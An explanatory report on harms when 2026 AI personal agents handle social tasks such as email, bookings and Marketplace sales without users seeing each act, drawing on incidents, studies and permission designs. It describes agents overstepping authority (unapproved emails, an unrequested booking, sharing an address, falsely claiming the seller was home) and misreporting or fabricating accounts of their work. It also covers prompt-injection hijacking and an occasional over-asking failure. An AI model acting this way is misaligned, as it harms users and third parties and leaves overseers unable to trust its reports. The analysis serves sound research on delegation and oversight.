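# Social and legal harms when AI agents handle social tasks out of their users' view

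## Handing a social task to an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions, such as sending a message or booking a table, as well as answer questions. During 2026 several companies released agents for the general public, and people began connecting them to their email, calendars and messaging accounts. Some of the tasks people hand over are social, such as replying, inviting, apologising, negotiating and complaining. The agent acts in its user's name, often without the user seeing each act beforehand. It may then go further than the user meant, breach a social norm, pass on someone else's private information, or harm someone without anyone being clearly accountable.

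Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported one of the mildest cases in August 2026. She had connected her email to Instinct, a personal assistant then open only to invited users, and it sent a message from her account without checking with her first. *Incident 1674* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes the message as innocuous, but Stanton still disconnected her email. The entry relies on a single press report of what she said. Instinct's operator, Spear Street Technology, later said it took early users' security concerns seriously and had made changes to prevent some actions. That is consistent with Stanton's story but doesn't confirm that Instinct sent the email without checking with her.

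Two public trackers of AI failures classify the message differently. *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the reports about Instinct as a hazard, meaning plausible future harm, because nobody has documented actual harm. The AI Incident Database lists the same email as an incident and names Stanton among the parties allegedly harmed.

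The OECD reads the email as a near miss, since an agent that sends a harmless message unasked may send a harmful one next. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, an opinion piece by the head of an organisation that works on AI governance, warns that the next such email could end someone's job or marriage, though she also treats the breach of trust as an injury already done. The near-miss reading explains why Stanton would disconnect her account, but it does not fully explain her complaint. Even if Spear Street could have guaranteed that every message would be harmless, most people would still want to know what was sent in their name and to whom, because the recipient will answer the message, remember it and hold them to it. Stanton had expected the assistant to check with her before sending, according to *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.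 Whatever the email contained, she lost the decision whether to say anything at all, and with it her grounds for believing that the assistant would ask next time.

### How an agent works

Suppose a user's friend, Ana, has written to invite them to dinner on Saturday, and the user gives the agent a goal by typing "deal with Ana's invitation". The agent's software passes the model a block of text containing the instruction, some saved notes about the user and a list of available tools. The model generates a plan (read the invitation, check Saturday, reply) and then a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its settings, such as a calendar search for Saturday from six o'clock. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text, which might show a train at seven. The model runs again on the longer text and produces the next step, perhaps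 an email declining with regret. This loop continues until the model produces a closing answer instead of another call. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes the company's own agent in similar terms, as breaking a project into smaller steps and completing them independently.

Connected accounts and memory make this loop useful over time. The user signs in to a service once, and the provider (the company that supplies the agent) stores the credential. This gives the agent its access, which is everything it is technically able to read or do. Memory consists of notes the software keeps from one conversation to the next. *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's launch announcement for its personal agent, gives the example of Muse remembering friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party.

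*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, a paper on agency law by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, says that the user of an AI agent "specifies ends, and the system chooses means". In its example, a user asks for a flight home that lands before a daughter's recital, and for the dentist to be rescheduled if the times clash. The user hasn't said what to tell the dentist. The means of a social task are mostly words addressed to other people, so an agent that chooses the means also chooses what the user will appear to have said.

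In the agent's loop, reading the calendar and writing to Ana are both tool calls, and nothing in the basic mechanism marks the email as more consequential. The provider has to add that distinction, either by training the model to stop and ask or by placing a check between the call and its execution. Meta describes a check of the second kind, in which a separate agent called the Sentinel runs on the same machine as Muse. The Sentinel must approve anything before it reaches the internet, and it asks the user for permission when needed. Whether a user gets asked about an email therefore depends on the product's design and settings, and can differ between two products that look alike on a phone screen.

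### Four degrees of delegation

Users can give an agent very different amounts of control over the reply to Ana. With the least control, the agent reads the invitation, finds the train in the calendar, and saves a polite refusal as a draft. The user reads it, perhaps makes it a little warmer, and sends it. If the agent has made a mistake, the user only has to edit the draft.

With confirmation, the agent drafts the reply and sends it only after the user approves it. The user still decides whether to send this message to this person, but only has to tap a button, and a user in a hurry may approve a sentence that he or she would never have written. Meta says that Muse checks with the user in this way before it sends an email or makes a purchase.

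Under a standing permission, the user agrees once, in advance, to a whole class of acts, typically by choosing "always allow". The agent then answers Ana without pausing. The user did decide, but before Ana's invitation existed and without her in mind. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press report on KSL, describes how Muse, acting under this kind of permission, gave a Toronto man's home address to a stranger who wanted his keyboard.

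In the most autonomous case, the agent acts without being asked. It finds an email from Ana while monitoring the inbox, or connects an old remark about her birthday with a free evening, and writes to her without the user bringing her up. Cheong and colleagues call this pro-activeness, meaning that an agent can trigger itself in response to events. Their example is an agent that drafts a reply and proposes a call when an important email arrives.

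That example also shows that an agent can start something on its own and still ask for approval before anything leaves the account. The large providers say their products work this way. Muse makes suggestions unprompted, but Meta says it asks before sending email. OpenAI's agents, called dots, do what the company calls proactive research through read-only connections, which keep them from sending messages without the user's permission, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). An act is fully unprompted only when the agent both starts and completes it on its own.

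Most users will use several of these degrees, depending on the task. The same person may let the agent decline newsletters freely, confirm its replies to colleagues, and write to family themselves. Dots let users make these choices explicit through what OpenAI calls Custom Rules, which sort actions into those the agent may perform independently, those that need approval and those it may never perform. The Stanton email looks like a mismatch between two degrees. Stanton believed the agent would ask her for confirmation, but it acted as if it had standing permission.

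### What makes a task social

A social task is one done by dealing with other people. Sorting photographs and renaming files are not social tasks. If an agent misnames a thousand files, the user can restore the old names from a backup, and nobody else needs to know. The reply to Ana is different because she interprets it. She will notice how quickly it came and whether it gives a reason, and she will read both in light of her friendship with the user, about which the agent has a few notes. She will also assume the user wrote the reply unless there is some sign that an agent did.

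She then acts on what she has read. If the reply is yes, she buys food for one more; if it is no, she may invite someone else. Cheong and colleagues point out that agents send confirmations, place holds and make representations on the user's behalf, which leads third parties to form expectations and rely on what the agent has done. Third parties here are people who are affected by an agent's act but are not its users. Older digital services carried a user's messages but rarely spoke or made commitments for the user.

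For the same reason, the user can't undo a message the agent has sent. The user can delete it from the sent folder, but Ana has already read it, and a second message explaining the first won't make her forget it. Vogel notes that a mistaken purchase may be refundable, while "an intimate disclosure cannot be taken back". Al Bayan makes a related point about Stanton's case, that some acts move beyond the user's account as soon as the agent performs them. Stanton prevented further emails by disconnecting the account, but she could not recall the one already sent.

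The line between social tasks and other tasks is not sharp. Vogel cites a *Forbes* report about the investor Jason Yeh, who asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. Instinct booked a table instead, and Yeh faced a $200 cancellation fee that he had never approved. The task was partly social, because a restaurant that holds a table relies on the booking, but the restaurant had set its fee in advance, so money could settle the matter. Ana has no cancellation fee, and the lack of an agreed price for letting a friend down seems to be much of the reason delegated social acts are hard to repair.

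Revoking an agent's access does not undo its earlier access either. Another Instinct tester, Claire Vo, said that she disconnected her Google account at 11 a.m. and received a summary of her email at 2 p.m. The OECD's summary describes this as continued access to her inbox. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent used email it had already retained, and nobody has confirmed that it kept reading her Gmail account. In one respect, this second version would be worse for users, because the agent still had her information even though disconnecting the account had worked.

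### The products of 2026

Early in the year, the best-known personal agent was OpenClaw, which users set up and run themselves. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* calls it viral, and users could give it access to their email. In September, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) described agents like OpenClaw as popular among developers and programmers but not yet widely used.

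Instinct removed the need for technical skill. Users call or send a text or WhatsApp message, and the assistant carries out the request with its own computer and phone number. It can, for example, call a restaurant that doesn't take online bookings. In Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale*, founder Noah Shinn likens the service to having "a superhuman operator" (translated from the newspaper's Italian). Al Bayan reports that Instinct grew from about 200 friends and relatives to more than 100,000 users by mid-September, but the later figure comes from one unnamed source and the company has not published its own count.

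Meta released Muse on 8 September 2026, at first in the United States. It is free for most uses and available through its own app or WhatsApp. Meta says in its announcement that Muse can fill in forms and negotiate on a person's behalf, and that it keeps working after the user closes the app. According to Meta, users choose whether Muse may only read their email or also send it, and they can consult a full record of what it has done and plans to do. Meta also warns that Muse may "make mistakes or take unexpected actions", KSL reports. Within weeks Muse was the most downloaded product in Apple's App Store, according to CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*.

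OpenAI announced dots, its personal AI agents, on 29 September. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and a user can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). OpenAI first offered dots to subscribers on its more expensive plans. It has since opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and to users in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI открыла доступ к персональному ИИ-агенту Dots подписчикам ChatGPT Plus*. The same report says that important actions still need the user's confirmation, and that OpenAI plans to give dots their own email addresses and let them take part in work meetings.

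Anthropic's assistant Claude can now send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without the user's approval if the user has enabled the option. This single setting moves the user from confirming each message to giving standing permission for everything the mailbox can send. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks*, an AI-generated summary, records no actual harm from the change.

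People have good reasons to want all this. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that agents are "unprecedentedly useful" and compared using one to handing someone your keys and a to-do list. Vogel, who argues for tighter permission rules, grants that the help can be transformative for people stretched by caregiving, a disability or a demanding job. She gives no figures, and Meta gives none for its claims that Muse gets more for a used car or lowers a bill. Her claim about carers and disabled people is still plausible. Someone who looks after a parent with dementia may owe replies to a clinic, a pharmacy and two siblings on the same evening. For a person who cannot easily speak on the telephone, an agent that makes the call is more than a convenience.

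But the relief comes largely from not having to attend to each message. A carer who must read and approve all four replies avoids typing them but is still interrupted. The users who stand to gain most from delegation therefore have the strongest reason to choose standing permissions, and would find it hardest to follow advice to confirm everything. They may also have the least time to check afterwards what the agent wrote.

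### Misuse and hijacking

Deliberate misuse and hijacking are neighbouring problems that raise different questions. In deliberate misuse, the user intends the harm. A fraudster who has an agent write affectionate letters to lonely strangers is at fault because the agent does what he asked. In hijacking, an outsider turns the agent against its user, usually through prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a webpage, email or document and the agent treats them as commands. Attackers can also exploit software flaws. Vogel reports that the security researcher Patrick Wardle exposed one in Muse's Mac app, which malware already on the computer could have exploited, and that Meta quickly patched it. Hed Kovetz, a security expert who told CBS News that he would love such help but does not yet trust it, distinguished hijacking from the possibility that an agent goes beyond what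 its user told it to do. Stanton's case is of the latter kind, since her aims were ordinary and no attack on her account has been reported.

It is not always clear whether an agent's failure results from an attack. Cheong and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and others (2026) in which agents disclosed 124 emails, including bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner presented the request as urgent. A thief might write such a request, but so might an impatient colleague with no bad intent. An agent that discloses the emails to the colleague has failed its owner even though nobody attacked it.

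## What the user has authorised

The agents that disclosed 124 emails to someone other than their owner had access to all of them, but the owner had never authorised them to pass the emails on. Software tends to blur the difference between access and authority, since a program with the right credential can act whether or not it is authorised. For social tasks, it helps to distinguish between access, authority, the wording of the instruction, and what the user would have wanted if asked.

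Suppose again that the user types "deal with Ana's invitation". The agent has access to the whole mailbox, so it could reply to Ana, but it could also forward her last ten emails to a stranger. The instruction is much narrower than that access, but it leaves open whether to accept. The agent's authority is what the user has entitled it to do, through the instruction, a setting or an earlier arrangement. It normally includes steps the task clearly needs, such as reading Ana's email, even if the user never mentioned them. What the user would have wanted is the answer they would have given if asked about this particular reply, with the seven o'clock train and the state of the friendship in mind.

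Authority comes from something the user has done, not from a prediction of what the user would have said if asked. A neighbour who takes a car without asking lacks permission, even if the owner would happily have lent it. Stanton's complaint about her innocuous email was of this kind. Conversely, a user who tells the agent to use its own judgement has authorised a refusal that the user may regret an hour later.

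### How an agent fills the gaps

To sell a keyboard, an agent needs an acceptable price, a place, a time and a tone, and the user may not have specified any of them. The agent fills them in from the listing, the notes or how such sales usually go, and in a message its guesses look the same as the user's decisions. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* makes the point that a user who asks an agent to "handle" a sale may only want it to run the conversation, while the agent may take the word as permission to decide whatever comes up.

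More careful wording helps only up to a point. An instruction to rename files can be complete, but in a social task another person replies and may raise something the user never considered, such as whether a friend can come along or whether the seller is at home. Much of what guides people's replies also never gets written down. The user knows that Ana is touchy about late refusals and acts on it, but writing all such things out for the agent would take longer than answering her.

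Users form some preferences only when they see a draft. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) quotes a student who had told an agent to send an email but still thought the agent should have waited for a review, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context".

### The keyboard sale in Toronto

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings. *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*, an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times, reports that he wanted to see whether it could spare him some bargaining. One listing was a Logitech keyboard for CA$15. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes Robb's screenshots, which show a buyer receiving a pickup location and promising to come between 8 and 10 p.m. The buyer arrived at about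 9:15 and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account answered "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available and did not know that anyone was coming. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave him a negative rating. *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, from the Czech site SMARTmania, reports that Muse apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and only then told Robb.

Most of this rests on Robb's own posts, screenshots and interviews, which NDTV Profit cautioned don't explain why the agent acted as it did. Robb first said he had approved nothing, but corrected this after going through the records with Meta's staff. While setting up Muse, he had allowed it to send automatic messages to prospective buyers, choosing "Allow Always" over permission for one occasion. SMARTmania adds that the messages followed a template containing a pickup address that Robb had entered himself.

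SiliconANGLE reports that Muse's Sentinel compares a proposed action with the policies the user has already approved, and notifies the user only if it finds no match. By pressing "Allow Always", Robb created such a policy, and Muse could then send messages that matched it without further approval from Robb. The table compares four of Muse's acts with the four things distinguished above. The last act concerned a different item that Robb was selling.

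| Muse's act | Within its access? | Within the instruction? | Within its authority? | What Robb would have wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the buyer's offer | Yes | Arguably | Doubtful | To decide for himself |
| Giving out his home address | Yes | Yes, for an agreed pickup | Only in part | To approve the buyer first |
| Writing "Yep, I'm here!" | Yes | No | No | No such message |
| Hinting at a price $100 below his minimum | Yes | No | No | No such hint |

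Press reports describe Robb's instruction without quoting it, so the doubtful entries depend on what he can reasonably have meant. The best argument that Muse could accept an offer is that bargaining usually ends in a deal. But Robb said he had expected Muse to check with him before accepting one. He had some reason to expect this because Meta had promised a check before purchases, and if he had been buying, Muse should have stopped for his approval. Meta says the British version, launched in November, needs separate approval for each purchase even if the user has connected the store and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Robb was selling, though, and people accept offers on Marketplace by sending a message, so Muse seems to have sent the acceptance under his permission for messages. He had probably authorised Muse to negotiate but not to accept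 an offer, whether or not the law would treat the result as a binding contract.

Sharing the address is the easiest of Muse's actions to defend. Robb had supplied it for pickups, and a buyer collecting a keyboard needs to know where to go. Meta said its review found no breach of his privacy settings. That finding and Robb's complaint can both be right, because he had meant the address only for buyers he had accepted, but the template included it without that condition. The standing permission then meant that he had no chance to apply the condition himself.

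That defence doesn't cover "Yep, I'm here!", because permission to answer buyers doesn't include permission to tell them something false about where the seller is. A canned phrase, rather than a misreading of the conversation, may have kept the buyer waiting, since Muse afterwards recommended changing the automatic replies so that they would no longer say Robb was at home without confirmation. Asking Robb to confirm would have worked well here, because he was the one person who knew that he wasn't available.

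The hint about the price differs from the rest because Robb had set a minimum in advance. The Associated Press reported that Muse "seemingly suggested" he would take $100 less, and Meta acknowledged the error without further comment. Robb's instruction was already clear, so a clearer one would not have prevented this. "Always allow" didn't lower the minimum, and at most it let the hint reach the buyer before Robb could see it.

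Other products offer more than the two choices Robb had. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a user answering an approval request can choose to allow future low-risk actions through the same account, while higher-risk ones may still need confirmation. This option would have helped Robb only if the software had rated a message containing his address as riskier than one about the keyboard's condition.

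### A search that became a booking

Robb had given a broad task and a broad permission, so what they covered is arguable. Jason Yeh, by contrast, had asked Instinct only for a search. Instinct booked a dinner table, which its access evidently allowed but Yeh had not requested, and the booking led to a $200 fee. Vogel mentions no standing permission that might have covered the booking.

Someone who asks which tables are free is often keeping a choice open, perhaps until a guest has answered or until he has seen the cancellation terms. A model could easily take the question as a request to book, because people who ask it usually want a table, and Yeh may well have wanted one. He had no reason to add "and don't book anything", since people rarely list the things they are not asking for. An agent that treats silence as permission will therefore treat almost everything as permitted.

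### Regret after a successful task

Pochampally and colleagues call the resulting dissatisfaction "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent acted competently, but regrets that it went beyond what he or she would have authorised. They distinguish this from the more familiar disappointment over bad output, and from "automation surprise", a term used in aircraft cockpit research for confusion about what an automated system has just done. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) surveys a wider range of delegation failures.

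The researchers recruited 20 undergraduate computer science students at Virginia Tech from 64 who answered a screening survey. All had used ChatGPT but not OpenClaw. In sessions of about 45 minutes, each student gave OpenClaw five tasks: find a tuition deadline in a folder, draft and send an email to a professor, compare three internship offers, plan two days, and check whether an assignment was ready to submit. The documents were invented and the email went to a test account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven measures, including success, trust and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

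| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Emailing the professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning two days | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking the submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted the agent to ask first more strongly for the email than for any other task, and the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .003 for each comparison). All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview. The researchers had rated the submission check as the task with the highest stakes, yet the students were content to let the agent do it without asking. The check only identified a file, which they could inspect before doing anything with it, whereas the email went out before they could review it. The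 planning task drew a similar but smaller reaction, with 8 of the 20 surprised that OpenClaw had saved a schedule to their folder without mentioning it.

The claim that regret is separate from the quality of the work is less well supported than the approval ratings. The email also got the lowest score for success, so students may have lost some trust because the email was mediocre. All students did the tasks in the same order, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their result is partly a reaction to one version of OpenClaw, which sent email without showing it to users first. The sample was small and technically skilled. The researchers expect that less experienced users would be even more cautious and that the reaction would be stronger with real recipients, but they didn't test either.

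The act is also hard to describe as unauthorised, because the task was to draft and send an email, and the student quoted earlier admitted having told OpenClaw to send it. The agent followed the literal instruction. The students seem to have understood "send" as "get this ready to send and show me", much as an employer who asks an assistant to send a delicate letter may expect to see it first. The study is good evidence that people expect to see messages to others before they go out, even when they don't say so. It doesn't show that an agent always lacks authority when its user regrets the outcome.

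### Whether granting access amounts to consent

A blunt reply to all these complaints is that the user gave the agent access to the account. Vogel reports that the White House adviser David Sacks made a similar argument when banks objected in October to personal agents operating inside customers' accounts. He said that customers had shared their data willingly and that these were "in no way cyberattacks". Sacks was talking about whether the agents were breaking in, but the reasoning extends naturally to what an agent does once it has access.

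The argument that the user has consented to everything the agent does within its access depends on three premises. The first is that the user knew what the agent would be able to do. The second is that the user connected the account freely and could have granted less access. The third is that anyone who knowingly and freely gives another the power to act for them agrees to the acts that power makes possible.

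Such a rule would be easy to apply, since it relies on recorded permissions rather than unspoken wishes. It would also respect the user's choice of settings. Robb did press "Allow Always", and the option would have been pointless if the product had kept asking before every message.

Users often lack the knowledge that the argument requires. Robb said that others could misunderstand the extent of the permission, as he had, and that Meta had promised to explain it more clearly. Pochampally and colleagues argue that people can't fully anticipate what a general-purpose agent will do, because the program that searches their files may also send their email. A user can know that an agent can write to buyers without knowing that it will tell one of them he is at home.

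How easily a user can grant narrower permission depends on the options offered. If Robb had to choose between "once" and "always", and picked "always" to avoid thirty interruptions, his choice is very little evidence that he agreed to share his address. It does show that he agreed to messages going out unseen, since he could have kept approving them one by one, but not that he agreed to whatever they might contain.

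The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that giving someone a power means agreeing to its use. This assumption fails even when no computers are involved. People give a cat-sitter the key to the whole house because no key opens the door only for feeding cats. A sitter who reads the owner's diary can't justify it by saying that the owner handed over the key. Rivera, who compared using an agent to handing over keys and a to-do list, told the Associated Press that the risk depends on "which keys you hand over". That is true of the risk, but the helper can learn what the owner wants done only from the list.

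The argument also implies that Robb consented to Muse hinting at a price $100 below his minimum, because its access allowed it to do so, even though Meta itself acknowledged the hint as an error. A defender might answer that Robb consented to the risk of errors, but that is a claim about who should bear the loss, and it can be true even if he didn't authorise the hint. Despite these objections, granting access is still evidence of authority, and the evidence is stronger where the provider has said plainly which acts the agent will take without asking again.

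### Narrower permissions

An agent's access shows little about what its user has authorised, so the user should state that separately. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Adam Schiavi, a physician and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, proposes an "authority envelope" that sets what an agent may do, to whom, where, with what data and under what constraints. He thinks an owner who lets an agent use email should also specify which categories of message it may send, to which recipients and for which purposes, and when it must stop or refer the matter back.

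An envelope for Robb's sale might have let Muse answer people who asked about a listing, discuss prices at or above his minimum, and refer any firm offer or request for the address to him. It would have ruled out at least three of the four acts. But it is easy to write in hindsight, and few sellers would have thought to forbid the agent to say that they were at home. After the incident Robb told Muse "don't agree to pickup unless you check with me", according to Business Today's *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address*. This rule is sensible, but it would not stop Muse from falsely saying "I'm here" during a pickup that he had approved.

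Nobody can list every exception in advance. The envelope doesn't strictly require such a list, because it names what the agent may do, and the agent asks the user about everything else instead of improvising. But permitted categories of message have exceptions inside them. "Are you home?" is a buyer's question about a listing, so an agent allowed to answer buyers' questions might answer it even if the user would not want it to. Narrower categories would catch more of these cases but require more rules and more interruptions. Pochampally and colleagues, who favour separate settings for sending email, searching files and writing files, warn that too many options may drive users towards settings that are far too loose or far too strict.

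Software can enforce some of the limits that users set. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, point out that a limit written into the agent's prompt works only as long as the model follows it. They propose that the user instead issue a machine-readable credential that identifies the agent, links it to the user and lists what it may do. A cryptographic signature lets others detect a forged or altered credential. The agent presents the credential to an online service, which can check the agent's identity, its user and its permissions before carrying out a request. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that people already use to sign in to websites and let an app see their calendar.

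South and colleagues give the example of booking a flight. A user could paste a card number into the agent's instructions and ask it to keep to a budget, but whether it did so would depend on the model's reliability. If the booking service instead stores the card and enforces a spending limit, it can refuse any purchase that exceeds the limit. They also distinguish authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorisation, which determines what they may do. A restaurant could be certain that Instinct was acting for Yeh without knowing whether he wanted the table.

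Later designs tie permission to single acts. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user authorises a transaction through a signed mandate bound to its contents. A mandate for dinner at one price can't be used for a different purchase. The paper's own protocol checks spending limits just before the transaction and then issues a credential that works only once. If the restaurant had required something like this, Yeh would have had to approve the booking before it could go through.

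An agent's actions may each be acceptable but harmful in combination, as when it gives out an address, agrees to an evening visit and tells the seller nothing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of the session so that it can reject prohibited combinations of actions. It can reject only the combinations that someone has thought to prohibit. The survey concludes that delegation needs a scope that others can verify and rules for maintaining that scope as the work changes.

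South and colleagues also propose turning permissions in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce and people can audit. This is most promising where an act takes a definite form, such as a payment, a booking or a price typed into a box. A rule that blocks offers below the minimum could miss Muse's hint that Robb might take less, because the hint was a remark in a chat, not an offer. A program that judges the meaning of each message could catch more, but it would make its own inferences about what the user meant. These schemes also depend on a receiving service that can check the agent's permissions. Ana's mail program has no mandate to compare with the reply, so it will show her whatever arrives from the user's account.

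## Why users do not notice what their agents did

Nothing on Ana's side will stop a bad reply, so the user has to see it in time to stop it. An act is out of view if the user does not learn what it is, or how it affects other people, early enough to prevent the harm.

### How an act stays out of view

In the simplest case, the agent never shows the user what it did. An agent dealing with Ana's invitation might decline it by email and also delete the dinner from a calendar the user shares with a partner. If its final message mentions only the email, the user has no reason to open the calendar. In the Virginia Tech study, OpenClaw similarly saved a schedule to the students' folders without telling them.

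Users can also miss an act that the agent did report. "I've sorted out Saturday with Ana" is true whether the agent accepted, declined, or told her about the train journey and the reason for it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) call this compression in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. The agent takes many steps but gives the user only a short summary, which can hide the step that mattered.

Sometimes the account is complete and honest but arrives too late. Jason Yeh could read the details of his restaurant booking once it was made, but by then cancelling would cost $200. Similarly, an approval prompt that appears after a payment or message has gone out "records consent too late", as Shi and DiFranzo put it.

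The agent may also misreport what it did, so even a user who checks can be misled. A user who sees what the agent did may still miss its effect if the person it hurt says nothing. The buyer who waited for Matt Robb's keyboard left a bad rating, but Ana, after reading a curt refusal, may stop inviting the user to dinner without saying why. The user may then assume she is busy.

### False reports

The same model that chooses an agent's tool calls also generates the final report of what the agent did. Unless the provider adds a check, no other program compares that report with the calls that actually ran. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also supply the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify the act.

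Business Insider has reported that the agent Instinct gave Mehdi Jamei a false account of how it had obtained a login code. Login codes usually arrive by text message or email, so a user who is misinformed about where an agent got one may also be wrong about which messages it can read.

A user of Google's Gemini also complained that it had drawn on stored personal context without consent, then claimed to have inferred the information, according to Common Dreams' *‘Caught Red-Handed’*. Gemini's visible reasoning included "I cannot divulge the source of my knowledge". The case comes from a study by the Center for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, which gathered users' posts on X and counted nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Other users described agents that claimed to have finished tasks they couldn't do. One coding agent, CofounderGPT, repeatedly said it had fixed a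 fault in a dashboard and invented data to support the claim.

The study calls these incidents scheming, and the researchers found them nearly five times as often by the end of the period as in October. Users' posts are weak evidence for either claim. More people were using agents by March, and a screenshot of a false statement can't show that the statement was part of a plan. But a user who relies on the statement is misled whether or not the model planned it.

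### What users report

The largest collection of such complaints comes mostly from people who use agents to write software. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, researchers at Georgia Tech and Microsoft gathered 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They searched these for "agentic delegation failures", in which an agent acting for a user departs from the user's expectations about how to carry out the task. They did not include cases where the agent just couldn't solve the problem.

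The researchers read posts until they had 120 that described such failures, and used these to draw up a first list of categories. They then used a language model to search larger samples for anything the list did not cover. The final taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups. A classifier built on the same model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. To test it, two researchers labelled 95 posts by hand. On average across the categories, about 95% of the failures it flagged were real, but it missed about a third of those the researchers found.

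| Group of failures | Share of the 6,623 instances |
|---|---|
| Running on without progress, wasting resources or stopping early | 29.0% |
| Departing from instructions or from the agreed plan | 26.8% |
| Misreporting actions, tools, surroundings or sources | 17.3% |
| Misjudging the limits of its authority | 15.7% |
| Poor conduct towards the user | 6.8% |
| Exposing information | 2.5% |
| Passing a check while missing its purpose | 1.9% |

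False accounts of the agent's own actions make up 10.3% of all instances, well over half of the misreporting group. One agent reported updating 15 files, but the user found that one of them still lacked the change. Another agent said it couldn't email anyone, although it had a Gmail connection. A user who believed that would have had no reason to check the sent folder.

In the group on authority, agents acting outside the task account for 7.5% of all instances, agents taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking for 4.2%, and agents asking for permission needlessly for only 1.2%. These shares of complaints don't measure how often agents fail, because people post about what annoyed or alarmed them and can only post about what they noticed.

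### Severe failures and hidden ones

The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026, nearly half of them software engineers. Each participant read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories of failure. For each category, they said whether they had experienced that kind of failure and rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category.

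Participants tended to think that the more severe failures were also harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the rank correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61 (p = 0.002), where −1 would mean that one order exactly reversed the other. The failures they considered both severe and hard to notice included going ahead without asking, falsely reporting an action, and getting around a security control, which had the highest average severity (4.24).

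The survey's participants estimated how noticeable a failure would be, but nobody tested whether they could spot one, so the survey doesn't quite show that the worst failures are the ones users miss. Participants may also have rated some failures as more serious because they seemed hard to detect. An agent that sends Ana a slightly wrong time, for example, does little damage if the user sees the mistake at once, but more if the user finds out on Saturday evening.

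The survey may undercount exposures of information, because participants could report only the ones they knew about. Only 1 of 14 participants reported experiencing an exposure, compared with 15 of 17 for an agent that gave in to the user's opinion against the evidence. Exposures may be rare, but they are also harder to notice than flattery or easy agreement, which users see in the conversation itself. Someone whose agent had leaked a friend's address without their knowledge would have answered "no". The researchers allow for this explanation, and found that participants tended to report more experience of the failures that were easier to notice (a rank correlation of 0.46).

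The same problem affects another of their findings. Participants who had experienced a failure considered it less serious and easier to notice than other participants did, and were more willing to keep delegating. They may have learned to cope with it, but only people who had noticed a failure could report having experienced one.

Users forget even failures they have noticed. Before showing any scenarios, the researchers asked each participant to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned excessive praise or apology unprompted, although it was familiar to 13 of the 16 people who later rated it. A provider that relies on users to volunteer complaints will therefore learn about only a narrow selection of failures.

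Programmers can also check and undo their agents' work more easily than other users can. One participant whose agent had gone too far compared the old and new versions of the code, discarded the changes and redid the work. The participant now reviews that comparison every time "rather than trusting the agent's summary". The user of a personal agent can check the sent folder, but cannot take back a message that Ana has already read.

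The study has a larger gap for social tasks. Its "social norm violation" group covers how the agent treats its user, including overconfidence, giving in to the user, flattery, and grading its own work too generously. None of the 23 categories obviously covers an agent that is rude to a third party such as Ana. The category for exposed information does include harm to third parties, as when an agent gave someone the names and reservation times of actual customers. Otherwise the taxonomy records failures from the perspective of the person who delegated the task, as its designers intended.

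### Supervision moves elsewhere

Shi and DiFranzo argue that when users stop watching each step, the work of checking the agent shifts elsewhere but still has to be done. Before the agent acts, someone has to decide what it may do and which actions need approval. While it acts, the software has to keep enough evidence to show when something has gone wrong. Afterwards, someone has to inspect the result and repair any damage, and someone has to hear any dispute.

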